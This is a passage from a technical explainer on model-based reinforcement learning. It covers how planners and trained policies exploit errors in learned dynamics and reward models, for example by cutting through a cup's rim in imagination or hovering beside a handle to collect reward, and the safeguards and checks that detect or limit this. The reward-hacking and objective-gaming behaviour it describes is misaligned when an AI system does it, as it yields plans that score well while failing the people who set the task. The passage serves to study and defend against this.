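true advantage = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²) × predicted advantage

If both standard deviations are 1, half of the predicted advantage is real. The best of ten plans has a predicted advantage of 2.2 points and a true advantage of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search doubles the overestimate but still finds a better plan.

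More searching makes the chosen plan worse if a few plans have very large errors in their predicted scores. Suppose one plan in 100 takes the gripper through the cup's rim, and errors in the dynamics model T̂ make the planner score all of these above every ordinary plan. A search of ten plans has about a 10% chance of including one, while a search of 1,000 will almost certainly include one. CEM then treats that plan as an elite and samples more plans like it.

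In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect by executing CEM's plan after every iteration of the search. In their Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a position shown in a goal image. The planner minimises the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while that distance kept falling.

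The researchers also executed 50 of the candidate plans from single iterations. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but by iteration 20 only 44% did. One likely reason is that CEM's candidates become more alike as the search narrows, so errors in the model account for more of the remaining differences.

A long search is harmful only in some cases. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems, and two of those six had no such failures.

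### Gaps and faults in the data

A neural network gives a prediction for any input, including states and actions far from its training data, where nothing has corrected its errors. A planner reaches such inputs whenever the errors there raise the predicted reward. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019) showed this on the half-cheetah after five episodes of training. The cross-entropy method (CEM) found action sequences with high predicted rewards, but the same actions produced much lower rewards in the environment.

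Unusual actions explain only part of the problem. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, the share of solved problems that the final plan lost fell from 52% to 37% on Wall but stayed at 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. Only 3% of the planned actions on Cube had been outside that range, so the planner was mostly combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

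The training data can also be wrong. In the Wall recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss was normal because the validation data had the same fault. It predicted only half the agent's real movement, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded in 82% of problems instead of 39%. The same fine-tuning with the original positions reached only 42%, though on a smaller set of 50 problems.

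### Errors that add up in one direction

The usual tests of compounding error run T̂ on recorded actions, where its errors partly cancel. If T̂ misplaces the gripper by 1 mm at each of 20 steps, randomly to the left or right, the total error is typically about 4.5 mm. But a planner can choose actions for which the errors all point the same way. If moving the imagined gripper to the right shortens the path to the handle, the highest-scoring plan may contain 20 errors to the right, which add up to 20 mm. The error along the chosen plan can therefore be several times larger than the error in a multi-step test on recorded data.

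### Contacts and other sharp changes

Touching the cup's rim changes the outcome suddenly, but a network trained on few contacts tends to smooth the change. Suppose the arm earns 1 point for each millimetre its path moves closer to the cup, and loses 50 points if it touches the rim. The model predicts a loss of only 0.5x² points for a path that overlaps the rim by x millimetres. The best path in the model then overlaps the rim by 1 mm, for a predicted gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, but this path tips the cup on the real arm.

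The error affects only a narrow band around the rim, so it adds little to the model's average error. But the planner ends up in that band because the fastest safe path runs along its edge.

In an early demonstration, Lutter and colleagues (2021) compared the reward that the planner predicted with the reward it then obtained. The planner rarely overestimated its reward when it used the true simulator, but often did with learned models. Apart from the humanoid, the worst cases were tasks with contact between two moving bodies, such as catching a ball in a cup and spinning an object with a finger.

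Lutter and colleagues conclude that modelling the contact was not the main difficulty, because the models reproduced the ball's collisions along recorded trajectories. The planner passed the ball through the cup by exploiting model errors near the sudden change at contact. For the humanoid, the planner overestimated the reward at almost every time step, and its plans showed the figure floating in mid-air.

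These planners averaged over ensembles of five networks, so ensembles were not enough to prevent exploitation. The humanoid result is dated, because later agents, including those Spieler and Behnke tested, can control simulated humanoids.

### Faults in predicted endings

Many tasks end early when the agent fails, so the dynamics model must also predict whether the episode ends at each step. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A policy that falls after ten steps earns a discounted total of 9.6 points. If the model never predicts the fall, the policy's estimated value is 100 points, about ten times its true value.

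Ha and Schmidhuber described the best-known case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained an agent inside a learned model of a level of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent's reward was the number of steps it survived, and the model predicted whether it had died. Some policies learned to move in ways that kept the modelled monsters from ever firing. When the model's randomness was turned down almost to zero, one policy survived about 2,100 steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, compared with about 210 for a random policy.

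A rollout can also end wrongly because the models detect a success that did not happen. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies in a video world model and uses a classifier to detect task success in each predicted image. Its training objective counts only the steps up to the first success. If such a classifier had an independent 0.5% chance of falsely detecting success in each image, a rollout of 100 images would have a 39% chance of at least one false success. Training would then reinforce the actions that led to it.

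### Gradients that follow model artefacts

A planner that uses gradients can combine many small errors that random sampling would hardly ever combine. Suppose a plan contains 210 numbers, and for each of them the model has a false slope of 0.5 points per unit, positive or negative. Moving every number by 0.01 in a random direction changes the predicted return by about 0.07 points. Moving each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the prediction adds 210 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.05 points, all of which come from the model's errors.

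Planners exploit errors in learned models in the same way that adversarial images exploit errors in image classifiers. Tian and colleagues optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier assigned a probability of 0.99 to it being a tabby cat. According to Boney and colleagues, a learned model can also become chaotic, which helps explain why gradients through long rollouts have high variance.

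Planners that only sample, such as CEM and MPPI, can also move towards a model's errors through repeated rounds of selection, so avoiding gradients is not a reliable defence. Other researchers had described CEM as comparatively robust to model error, but all the planners that Tian and colleagues tested were CEM or MPPI.

### Video world models that train robot policies

The clearest recent evidence comes from robot policies trained in video world models. Researchers call a predicted video a *hallucination* when it looks plausible but shows the wrong outcome. For example, the video may show the gripper lifting a cup when the real gripper has closed on air. *PlayWorld* (2026) explains that hallucinations are hard to avoid because small errors in contact timing, object position or contact force can change the outcome completely.

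These errors tend to favour success even before a planner exploits them. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual outcomes for 240 action sequences from four robot policies. The baseline world model often showed failed grasps as successes. A line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and almost exactly 100% for one that always does. A policy trained in such a model would therefore earn reward for some of its failures.

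In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people checked 50 predicted clips of simulated manipulation tasks, each eight frames long, and judged 18 to be hallucinated. A rollout made of many such clips has many chances to go wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tracked a policy's success during training, both in their world model and in the actual environment. Success in the model could keep improving while success in the environment lagged behind. The policy's actions had moved away from the data on which the world model was trained. To test this explanation, the researchers varied the data and measured the policy's average success on two sets of tasks:

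| Real trajectories used to train the world model | Final success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 trajectories from the original policy added less than 2 points, while the same number from the improved policy added almost 7. The original data apparently lacked the situations that the improved policy reached.

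Exploitation can cancel the benefit of a world model. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) compared several ways of training a policy with the same number of real trajectories. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison on other simulated tasks, using a rival system, WMPO, as the example of a fixed world model.

| Success in simulation | Before training | Real trajectories only | Fixed world model | Updated world model |
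|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 40.5% | 44.6% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* | 30.2% | 77.2% | 73.3% | 76.2% |

In the second study, the policy did worse with a fixed world model than with no model, and it needed about 169 rounds of training to reach a high success rate, compared with 103. Training on real trajectories was already very effective there, so a world model could improve the policy less and its errors mattered more. In the first study, the same budget of real trajectories achieved little by itself, and even a fixed model helped, except on the longest tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to build up.

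The 69.5% reflects more than updating, because Jiang and colleagues' system also has a different world model and starts some rollouts close to difficult moments. Both studies suggest that a fixed model is risky when the policy changes a lot, but neither suggests that imagined training is useless.

### How a wrong reward and wrong dynamics combine

With a learned reward, the planner can exploit errors in the reward model r̂ as well as in the dynamics model. Ibarz and colleagues reported both problems in their work with video prediction, and the planner's performance became inconsistent.

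The table gives an invented example with four plans for the robot arm. It shows what r̂ predicts and what people would say for both the imagined and the real movement.

| Plan | Imagined, r̂ | Imagined, people | Real, r̂ | Real, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cut across the rim | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hover beside the handle | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Press against the cup | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

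Cutting across the rim is model exploitation, because the dynamics model is wrong while the learned reward r̂ is sound. People would be right to like the imagined movement if it were possible, and r̂ correctly gives the real movement a low score.

**Sound dynamics, wrong reward.** Hovering beside the handle is reward hacking. A perfect simulator would not help, because r̂ overrates the real movement too.

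The dynamics model T̂ wrongly predicts that the gripper can sink 3 mm into the side of the cup without moving it. No real clip shows this, so the reward model r̂ was never trained on a label for anything similar and happens to score it 9. Correcting only the dynamics model would lower the plan's score to 1, and correcting only the reward model would lower it to 4. The ordinary approach scores 7, so pressing against the cup scores higher only when both models are wrong.

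The third case is also easy to misdiagnose. If the team scores both the imagined and the real movement with r̂, the score drops from 9 to 1, as it does for the path across the rim, and the dynamics model appears to cause the whole 8-point drop. But a sound reward model would have given the imagined movement only 4 points, and the planner would never have chosen it. The team would find the error in r̂ if it asked people to judge the imagined clip as well.

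Small prediction errors can also distort the score gradually. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* gives a bound for a reward model whose output changes by at most L per unit of change in its input. Over h steps,

error in the total score ≤ L × (δ₁ + γδ₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹δ_h)

where δ_j is the difference between the predicted and the real observation at step j. Suppose L is 0.05 points per millimetre and the prediction is wrong by j millimetres at step j. Without discounting, the score can be wrong by 10.5 points after 20 steps, but by only 2.75 after 10.

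The bound covers only the error that false observations cause, not any error r̂ makes on real ones. It also offers no protection if the reward is binary. Jiang and colleagues give a reward of 1 when their classifier's estimated probability of success is at least 0.5, so a tiny change in the predicted image can move the estimate from 0.49 to 0.51 and the reward from 0 to 1.

### More optimisation between label updates

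A fast dynamics model also makes it easier for a policy to exploit errors in r̂. A policy trained on a real arm changes slowly enough for people to see its behaviour at many intermediate stages. In a dynamics model, it can go from a first attempt to extreme behaviour in minutes, before anyone has labelled another clip.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how too much optimisation against a learned reward lowers the true one. They worked with language models and used a large reward model in place of people. Its labels trained smaller reward models, which the researchers then optimised against. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of n responses according to the small model, the large model's score followed the curve

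true score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n measures how strongly the selection changes the responses. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true score is 0.76 for the best of 10 responses, peaks at 0.83 for the best of 43 and drops to 0.66 for the best of 1,000. Reward models with more parameters or more training data could withstand more optimisation.

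These experiments had no dynamics model, because the language model's responses were real. Jiang and colleagues' 2026 training curves show a similar divergence when both the reward and the dynamics were learned. After they refined the world model with data from the improved policy, success in the model moved closer again to success in the environment, which suggests that the learned dynamics caused much of the gap. However, their learned reward was a classifier that only had to recognise a completed task, which is simpler than judging whether people would like a movement. A reward model trained on comparisons may be easier to exploit.

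The team therefore has to choose how many imagined steps to run between label updates. If the policy used to practise on the real arm for an hour between rounds of labels, an hour in a model that runs 100 times faster means 100 times as much optimisation against the same r̂.

### When replanning corrects the errors

With MPC, the planner observes the real state before every decision, so it can often correct mistakes that are small and reversible. If T̂'s prediction of the gripper's position is off by 1 mm per step, the planner observes the true position 50 ms later and adjusts.

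Tian and colleagues' results support this. On Wall, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan from where the agent ended up raised this to 88%. An agent that goes to the wrong side of a wall can turn round when it replans. On Cube, success was 64% with a single plan and 70% with replanning. Replanning does not explain the whole result, because each search also stopped after ten iterations, before the plans became worse.

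The effect of each action on the final result shows when replanning is enough. Let V*(s) be the best return that the arm could still achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) the best it could achieve after taking action a there. The expected return that the arm loses compared with perfect control is

loss = expected sum of γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] along the real trajectory

The arm might lose only 0.1 points for a slightly misplaced movement, because the next action can correct it. Twenty such movements would lose it at most 2 points. It loses 50 points for tipping the cup, plus the 10 for touching the handle if the handle is then out of reach. Even a perfectly accurate later plan can't recover those 60 points.

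The arm may also have no time to react. At half a metre per second, the gripper travels 25 mm between decisions. If the rim is 20 mm away and T̂ predicts no contact, the gripper hits the cup before the next observation. Frequent decisions also give the planner more chances to make such a mistake. If each decision independently had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible error, an arm that makes 100 decisions in five seconds would have a 63% chance of at least one.

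Replanning can fail even when nothing irreversible happens, because each new search uses the same wrong model. Suppose a heavy cup does not move when the arm pushes it, but T̂ predicts that it will slide on the next step. Each new plan relies on that same prediction, so the arm keeps pushing. Lutter and colleagues' planner replanned 50 to 100 times a second and still failed with the humanoid.

A policy trained in imagination also observes the real state at every step, but it does not search again. It takes the actions that worked in the world model. If closing the gripper 5 mm short of the cup counted as a successful grasp in the model, the policy will do the same on the real arm, even if it observes the gap perfectly.

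Replanning does not correct a wrong reward model either. When the gripper hovers beside the handle, the arm observes its position correctly, but r̂ gives that position a high score, so the next plan is to keep hovering.

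## Detecting and limiting exploitation

A team cannot tell from a predicted return whether the planner has found a good plan or an error in the models. To find out, the team has to execute some of the plans and compare the results with the predictions. The four checks below do this, and the early ones need only a few real runs, while the last also needs people's time.

### Error along the planner's own plans

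The team chooses, say, 30 starting positions for the arm, has the planner make a 20-step plan from each, and executes every plan to the end. It doesn't let the planner replan, because replanning would correct part of the error. After each step it records how far the gripper is from its predicted position. It then calculates the same error for held-out recordings. In an invented example, the average errors are:

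| Prediction step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out recordings (mm) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Planner's plans (mm) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

After one step the errors are equal, so a one-step test would not reveal the problem. After 20 steps the error along the planned movements is more than four times as large, because the planner has found actions whose errors add up. If the path passes the rim with 10 mm to spare, this model is accurate enough for plans of fewer than ten steps. A sudden jump in error at one step would suggest a contact that the model failed to predict.

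To follow progress over time, the team should repeat the check from the same starting positions, because an average over the latest data can mislead. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a method that explores uncertain situations. On image-based tasks, the method's dynamics model at first had a higher error than Dreamer 3's because it had to predict more varied data, but its error was later much lower.

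### Predicted and actual return as the search continues

Next, the team runs the planner with increasing effort and executes the best plan at each level. The reward model r̂ scores both the imagined and the real trajectories. The numbers are again invented:

| CEM iterations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Actual return | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

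The gap between predicted and actual return grows from the start, which is normal when a planner selects the highest of many uncertain scores. Longer searches still produce better plans up to ten iterations. After that, the actual return falls while the predicted return keeps rising, so the team should stop the search at about ten.

For a policy trained on imagined rollouts, the number of policy updates replaces the number of CEM iterations. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots in models learned from fixed recordings. Without safeguards, the policies at first did about as well as some established methods. On three of the four robots, performance could then drop quickly after a few hundred updates, which a single test early in training would have missed.

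### Rank agreement over several policies

The models also have to rank very different behaviours correctly. To check this, the team might rank five policies by imagined return and by real return, then compare the two rankings. The five could be the current policy, two older versions, one that imitates an operator and the new candidate.

Real returns are noisy, so the test needs policies whose true returns differ clearly. If a policy's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 3.2. Two policies that are truly 3 points apart could easily come out in the wrong order. The test also needs enough policies, because a useless model would order three correctly by chance once in six attempts, but five correctly only once in 120.

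In related work, Kidambi and colleagues compared predicted and real returns with their own safeguard in place. The two stayed close throughout training, and the predicted return never substantially exceeded the real one. However, they were comparing successive versions of one policy under a known reward, which is easier than ranking unrelated behaviours under a learned reward.

### The swap test

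When predicted and real results differ, the team needs to know which model to repair. The swap test takes one plan and replaces the learned parts of its score one at a time:

1. The dynamics model T̂ predicts the trajectory and r̂ scores it. The predicted return is 100.
2. The arm executes the same actions, and r̂ gives the real trajectory a return of 60.
3. People judge the real trajectory, and their judgements correspond to a return of 50.

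Only the dynamics change between steps 1 and 2, so the dynamics error accounts for 40 of the 50 missing points. The other 10 come from the reward error, since only the scoring changes between steps 2 and 3. In this case the team should start by collecting transitions.

People's comparisons don't give point values, so step 3 needs a scale. The team can ask people to compare the new trajectory with reference trajectories whose values the team has already established with many labels. If people prefer the new trajectory to a 50-point reference about half the time, it is also worth about 50 points.

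The split between reward error and dynamics error can depend on the order of the swaps, as with the gripper that sank into the side of the cup. If people rate the imagined trajectory at only 70, the reward error accounts for 30 of the missing points and the dynamics error for 20. If the two orders give very different splits, the team should plan to repair both models.

A single run also cannot separate a dynamics error from bad luck, so the team has to run each plan several times. If the planner uses a terminal value function, an outdated V̂ can inflate the predicted return, so the team should compare only the rewards within the plan. Two errors can also cancel. If T̂ adds 20 points and r̂ removes 20, the gap is zero and the test misses both errors. The test covers only plans the planner chose, so it never reveals a good plan that the models underrated.

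### Shorter plans and less search

The simplest safeguard is to use the model less. A shorter horizon leaves fewer steps for errors to build up, which is why MBPO uses short branches and is also the idea behind the safe-horizon formula. Frequent replanning corrects small, reversible errors but requires a new search for every decision.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat exploitation as a form of overfitting. A planner that can choose from more policies can fit the model's errors more closely, just as a flexible curve can fit the noise in a small dataset. They prove that if the planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies,

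loss ≤ (best policy overall − best policy in the set) + 2 × (largest misjudgement of any policy in the set)

If all policies are allowed, no points are lost by excluding the best one, but the model's estimate for some policy might be off by 10 points, which gives a bound of 2 × 10 = 20. A smaller set might exclude the best policy and lose 4 points, but the model's estimates for the policies in it might be off by at most 3. The bound is then 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

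Lowering the discount factor during planning is one such restriction. In random problems with ten states, Arumugam and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that an intermediate discount factor led to the best policies, and that the best factor rose as the model got more data. Lowering the factor enough to shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 reduces the worst-case effect of model error at least 100-fold, but up to 90 of 100 points of reward may then lie beyond the horizon.

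Another restriction is to plan as if some of the actions will be random. A path that passes the rim with half a millimetre to spare then scores badly, because a random action would probably tip the cup. In the same random problems, planning with a moderate share of random actions gave the best results, and the best share fell as the amount of data increased.

The researchers also limited the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. They learned a dynamics model from 40,000 recorded episodes and used it to train policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks always did better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual environment.

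All these restrictions need tuning with real runs, and the best settings depend on the model's accuracy. If a new r̂ rewards behaviour that takes longer to plan, a search limit that worked before may stop the planner from finding that behaviour.

### Penalising uncertainty

A more selective approach is to lower the score of a plan where the dynamics model is likely to be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

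r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the dynamics model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example with two plans for the arm, u is added up along each plan:

| Plan | Predicted return | Total u | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the rim | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Around the cup | 8 | 1 | 7 |

Without the penalty, the planner chooses the path close to the rim, but with λ = 1 it chooses the path around the cup. The choice changes at λ = 2/3.

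MOPO's guarantee follows from comparing next states. At each step, an error in T̂ can send the imagined arm to a state with a higher value than the real next state. The discounted sum of these differences is exactly the amount by which the model overrates the policy. If λu is at least as large as the difference at every step, the penalised return can't exceed the true return. Maximising it therefore raises a lower bound on the true return, and the resulting policy satisfies

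true return ≥ J(π) − 2λ × (total expected u along π in the model), for every policy π

The new policy should be almost as good as the one that collected the data, because u should be small for movements that appear in the data.

In practice, nobody knows a reliable upper limit for the error. The λ from the theory can also be very large. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so a u of 0.01 would subtract 0.99, almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

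The original MOPO bases its penalty on each network's own predicted spread, so it can penalise an action whose outcome is random but well understood. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically based on disagreement between networks. A later adaptation for robots, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), penalises high epistemic uncertainty.

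Two of MOPO's experiments closely resemble a change of reward. Each reuses transitions recorded while a simulated animal learned to run forward, but with new rewards for a different movement.

| Average return | Best recorded trajectory | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, jumping while running | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at a 30-degree angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

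Both policies outperformed the best trajectory in the data, so the penalty did not confine them to recorded behaviour. The unpenalised method failed almost completely on the ant task.

MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of 12 standard datasets of recorded behaviour. The exception was a one-legged hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and imitating the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also remarks that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance in the dataset.

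A learned reward adds two difficulties. First, λ needs retuning whenever the scale of r̂ changes, as MPPI's temperature does. Second, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the guarantee assumes the reward is known. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as an extra part of the predicted state, so that u covers errors in both. For a reward learned from comparisons, a team could also train several reward models and subtract their disagreement from the predicted reward.

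### Stopping at unknown states

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four dynamics networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the imagined rollout moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. Otherwise, it continues with the ordinary reward.

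If the arm has to cross two steps of unfamiliar space to reach the handle, MOPO subtracts a penalty for those steps and lets the plan continue, while MOReL ends the plan at the first unfamiliar step. MOReL's rule is harder to exploit but sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 5 mm, it applies no penalty for a disagreement of 4.9 mm but rules out the plan at 5.1 mm.

MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and recordings. On the 12 datasets that MOPO also used, it averaged 64.4, compared with MOPO's 36.6. It scored 108.7 on the hopper data where MOPO had failed, so a cautious method can still match the expert behaviour in its data.

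MOReL's guarantee weakens if the best policy soon enters unknown states, because the error bound includes a term proportional to γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the policy first enters one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, γ^T is 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 200. Better recordings can delay the first unknown state. MOReL's return for the half-cheetah was 6,028 with recordings from a partly trained policy, compared with 2,698 with the same amount of data from random actions.

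*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in a similar way to HALT, but gives zero reward afterwards instead of a large negative one. If the reward model is rescaled to a mean of zero, many ordinary states score below zero, so the planner could get a higher return by stopping early. A team that uses HALT should check after every reward update that −κ is still lower than any reward r̂ gives.

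### Keeping plans near the data

Boney and colleagues penalise transitions that look unlike the recorded ones. They train a second network to assign each transition an *energy* E, which is low when the transition resembles the data. The training procedure adds random noise to recorded transitions, and the network learns an energy whose slope leads back to the originals. The planner then maximises

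Σ [ r(s, a) − α E(s, a, s′) ]

This works much like ReQueST's likelihood term, but it guides the robot's actions instead of the choice of queries.

On the half-cheetah after five episodes of training, the penalty kept predicted and actual rewards close during the search and led to better plans. With an ensemble trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised the average return from 10,955 to 13,052, although both results varied by nearly 3,000. It did not improve results on three tasks with few controls.

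A simulated ant learning from scratch walked reasonably well after just over three minutes of experience. On the half-cheetah, the method learned fast at first, but PETS and model-free methods later overtook it. The researchers suggest that it lacked a way to explore. This would be a particular problem after the reward changes, because the new task may require movements missing from the old data.

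Similarity to the data is also only a rough guide to a dynamics model's accuracy. The model may predict an unfamiliar movement through empty space well but be badly wrong about a familiar-looking one that just touches the rim.

### Collecting data where the planner goes

Penalties steer the planner away from the model's errors. The team can correct those errors by running the planner's plans in the real environment and retraining the model on the resulting transitions. The next plan may exploit a different error, so the team has to repeat the process.

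This creates a conflict over uncertainty. During optimisation, the policy should avoid situations that the model cannot predict. During data collection, the robot should seek them out, because they teach the model most. COPlanner handles both with one planner. The policy proposes a few actions, five in most of the experiments, and the planner follows each for a few steps in an ensemble of dynamics models. It then picks the action with the highest

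predicted reward + α × disagreement

In imagined rollouts α is negative, and in the real environment it is positive. With the settings for tasks without images, −2 and +1, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Reward | Disagreement | Score in imagination | Score in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar approach | 8 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar approach | 7 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The policy is trained on the familiar approach in the model, while the robot tries the unfamiliar one. Exploration still takes reward into account, so the robot doesn't spend time testing all the ways it could fall.

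Wang and colleagues report that COPlanner improved MBPO's performance by 16.9% and 32.8% on two sets of simulated control tasks, and Dreamer 3's by 9.6% on tasks with camera images. When they tested COPlanner's exploration and caution separately, exploration helped more. With caution alone, one training run failed to learn a task with sparse rewards, probably because the policy avoided the uncertain situations that contained the reward.

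The extra planning takes computing time, and on hardware the exploration still needs safety limits.

### Asking people whether a prediction is realistic

When testing a policy in the real world is too dangerous, people may be able to correct the dynamics model by watching its predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking them which of two imagined clips is more physically realistic, rather than which is better, so that they don't reward an impossible shortcut.

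The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces each clip's return with its log-likelihood under the dynamics model:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

P(σ₁ judged more realistic) = exp ℓ(σ₁) / (exp ℓ(σ₁) + exp ℓ(σ₂))

Suppose T̂ gives a probability of 0.6 to the gripper passing through the rim and 0.3 to it stopping there. The formula predicts that people will choose the first clip with probability 0.6/0.9, or 67%. If they choose the second, training shifts probability towards stopping.

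A yes-or-no answer contains little information about a whole transition model. With clips chosen without regard to uncertainty, learning simple games from scratch took about a million labels to do as well as training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained ensemble and generates more clips where its networks disagree. After each round, it updates the models and looks for remaining disagreement.

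In a 10 by 10 grid maze, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the labelled clips were sampled evenly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 evenly sampled labels made the original model slightly worse, while RENEW improved it.

At five seconds per comparison, 1,600 labels would take a person just over two hours, while a million would take nearly 1,400 hours. But these results are only a proof of concept, because a program with access to the true dynamics supplied error-free labels. They also measure prediction accuracy, not how much a planner's real return would improve. The method targets obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls. A person would probably notice those, but not a cup sliding 3 mm too far.

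### Limiting imagined training to its measured reliability

Instead of changing individual plans, a team can reduce how much the policy learns from an unreliable model. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* does this for vision-language-action policies. In each training stage:

1. The robot collects a small number of real trajectories, and these update the video world model and a network that scores progress towards the goal.
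2. The world model replays the recorded actions, and the method compares its images and progress scores with the real trajectories.
3. The measured error sets the share of imagined data in training, ρ, and the length of imagined rollouts, h. A larger error lowers both.
4. A separate network estimates the error of each imagined segment. Segments with a low estimated error enter training more often and have more influence.

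The overall training loss is

loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on real data + ρ × loss on imagined data

The paper bounds the effect of wrong predictions by a constant times ρ × h × error, provided that the measured error is at least as large as the error at every step. If the error doubles, halving the rollout length h keeps the bound the same. In practice, the measured error is an average, so some rollouts may exceed the bound.

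With these controls, the policy succeeded in 79.7% of simulated tasks, 2.5 points more than with only real trajectories and 3.5 more than with an updated world model and no controls. It reached high success rates after 92 stages, compared with 140 for the updated model without controls. Adding the controls to a fixed world model raised success by less than 2 points, to 75.1%, which was lower than training without a model. Measuring reliability therefore works best when new data also correct the model.

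The method also adapted policies to two tasks on a physical robot, using 50 demonstrations of each and no further practice on the robot. It succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for an updated world model without the controls, though the 95% confidence intervals (65–90% and 45–74%) overlap. The estimated errors of imagined segments correlated with the actual errors at 0.68, but at 0.64 deeper into the rollouts, where the estimates matter most for long plans.

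### How the safeguards fail

**The ensemble agrees and is wrong.** If all the training data show careful approaches, five networks may all predict that the gripper can move straight through the rim. In the two-plan example, suppose the path close to the rim has a total u of 0.5 instead of 4. Its penalised score is then 9.5, and the planner chooses it over the path around the cup. The planner's search also favours such cases, because an underestimated u raises the score just as an overestimated reward does. Methods that collect data or labels where the networks disagree can also miss the error. The team should therefore check whether plans with a low u have low prediction errors on the arm.

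**A strong penalty can block good plans.** It may keep the arm doing what it did before the reward changed. Comparing the plans chosen at several values of λ shows how much the penalty lowers the predicted return. People can then watch the higher-scoring plans and decide which are worth testing carefully.

Penalising uncertainty in the dynamics model also does nothing to prevent reward hacking, and can encourage it. Hovering beside the handle is easy to predict, so it keeps its full learned reward, while a good but less familiar grasp is penalised.

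The checks require running doubtful plans on the real arm, and some of those plans could break it or injure someone. Using a plastic cup, a lower speed or a separately built simulator reduces the risk, but each can change the dynamics. A plastic cup slides more easily than a porcelain one, and a slow movement may not reveal that the arm overshoots at full speed. If there is no safe way to test a movement, a fixed limit on position, speed or force should prevent it, whatever the learned models predict.

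### Releasing a policy in stages

Before the first stage, the team sets numerical limits for prediction error, lost return and contact force. Setting them after seeing the results would tempt the team to choose limits the policy already meets.

1. **Recordings.** The team tests T̂ and r̂ on held-out transitions and labels, and checks whether the ensemble's disagreement is higher where the errors are larger.
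2. **Imagined plans.** People watch the highest-scoring plans at several levels of search and mark any that look impossible or undesirable.
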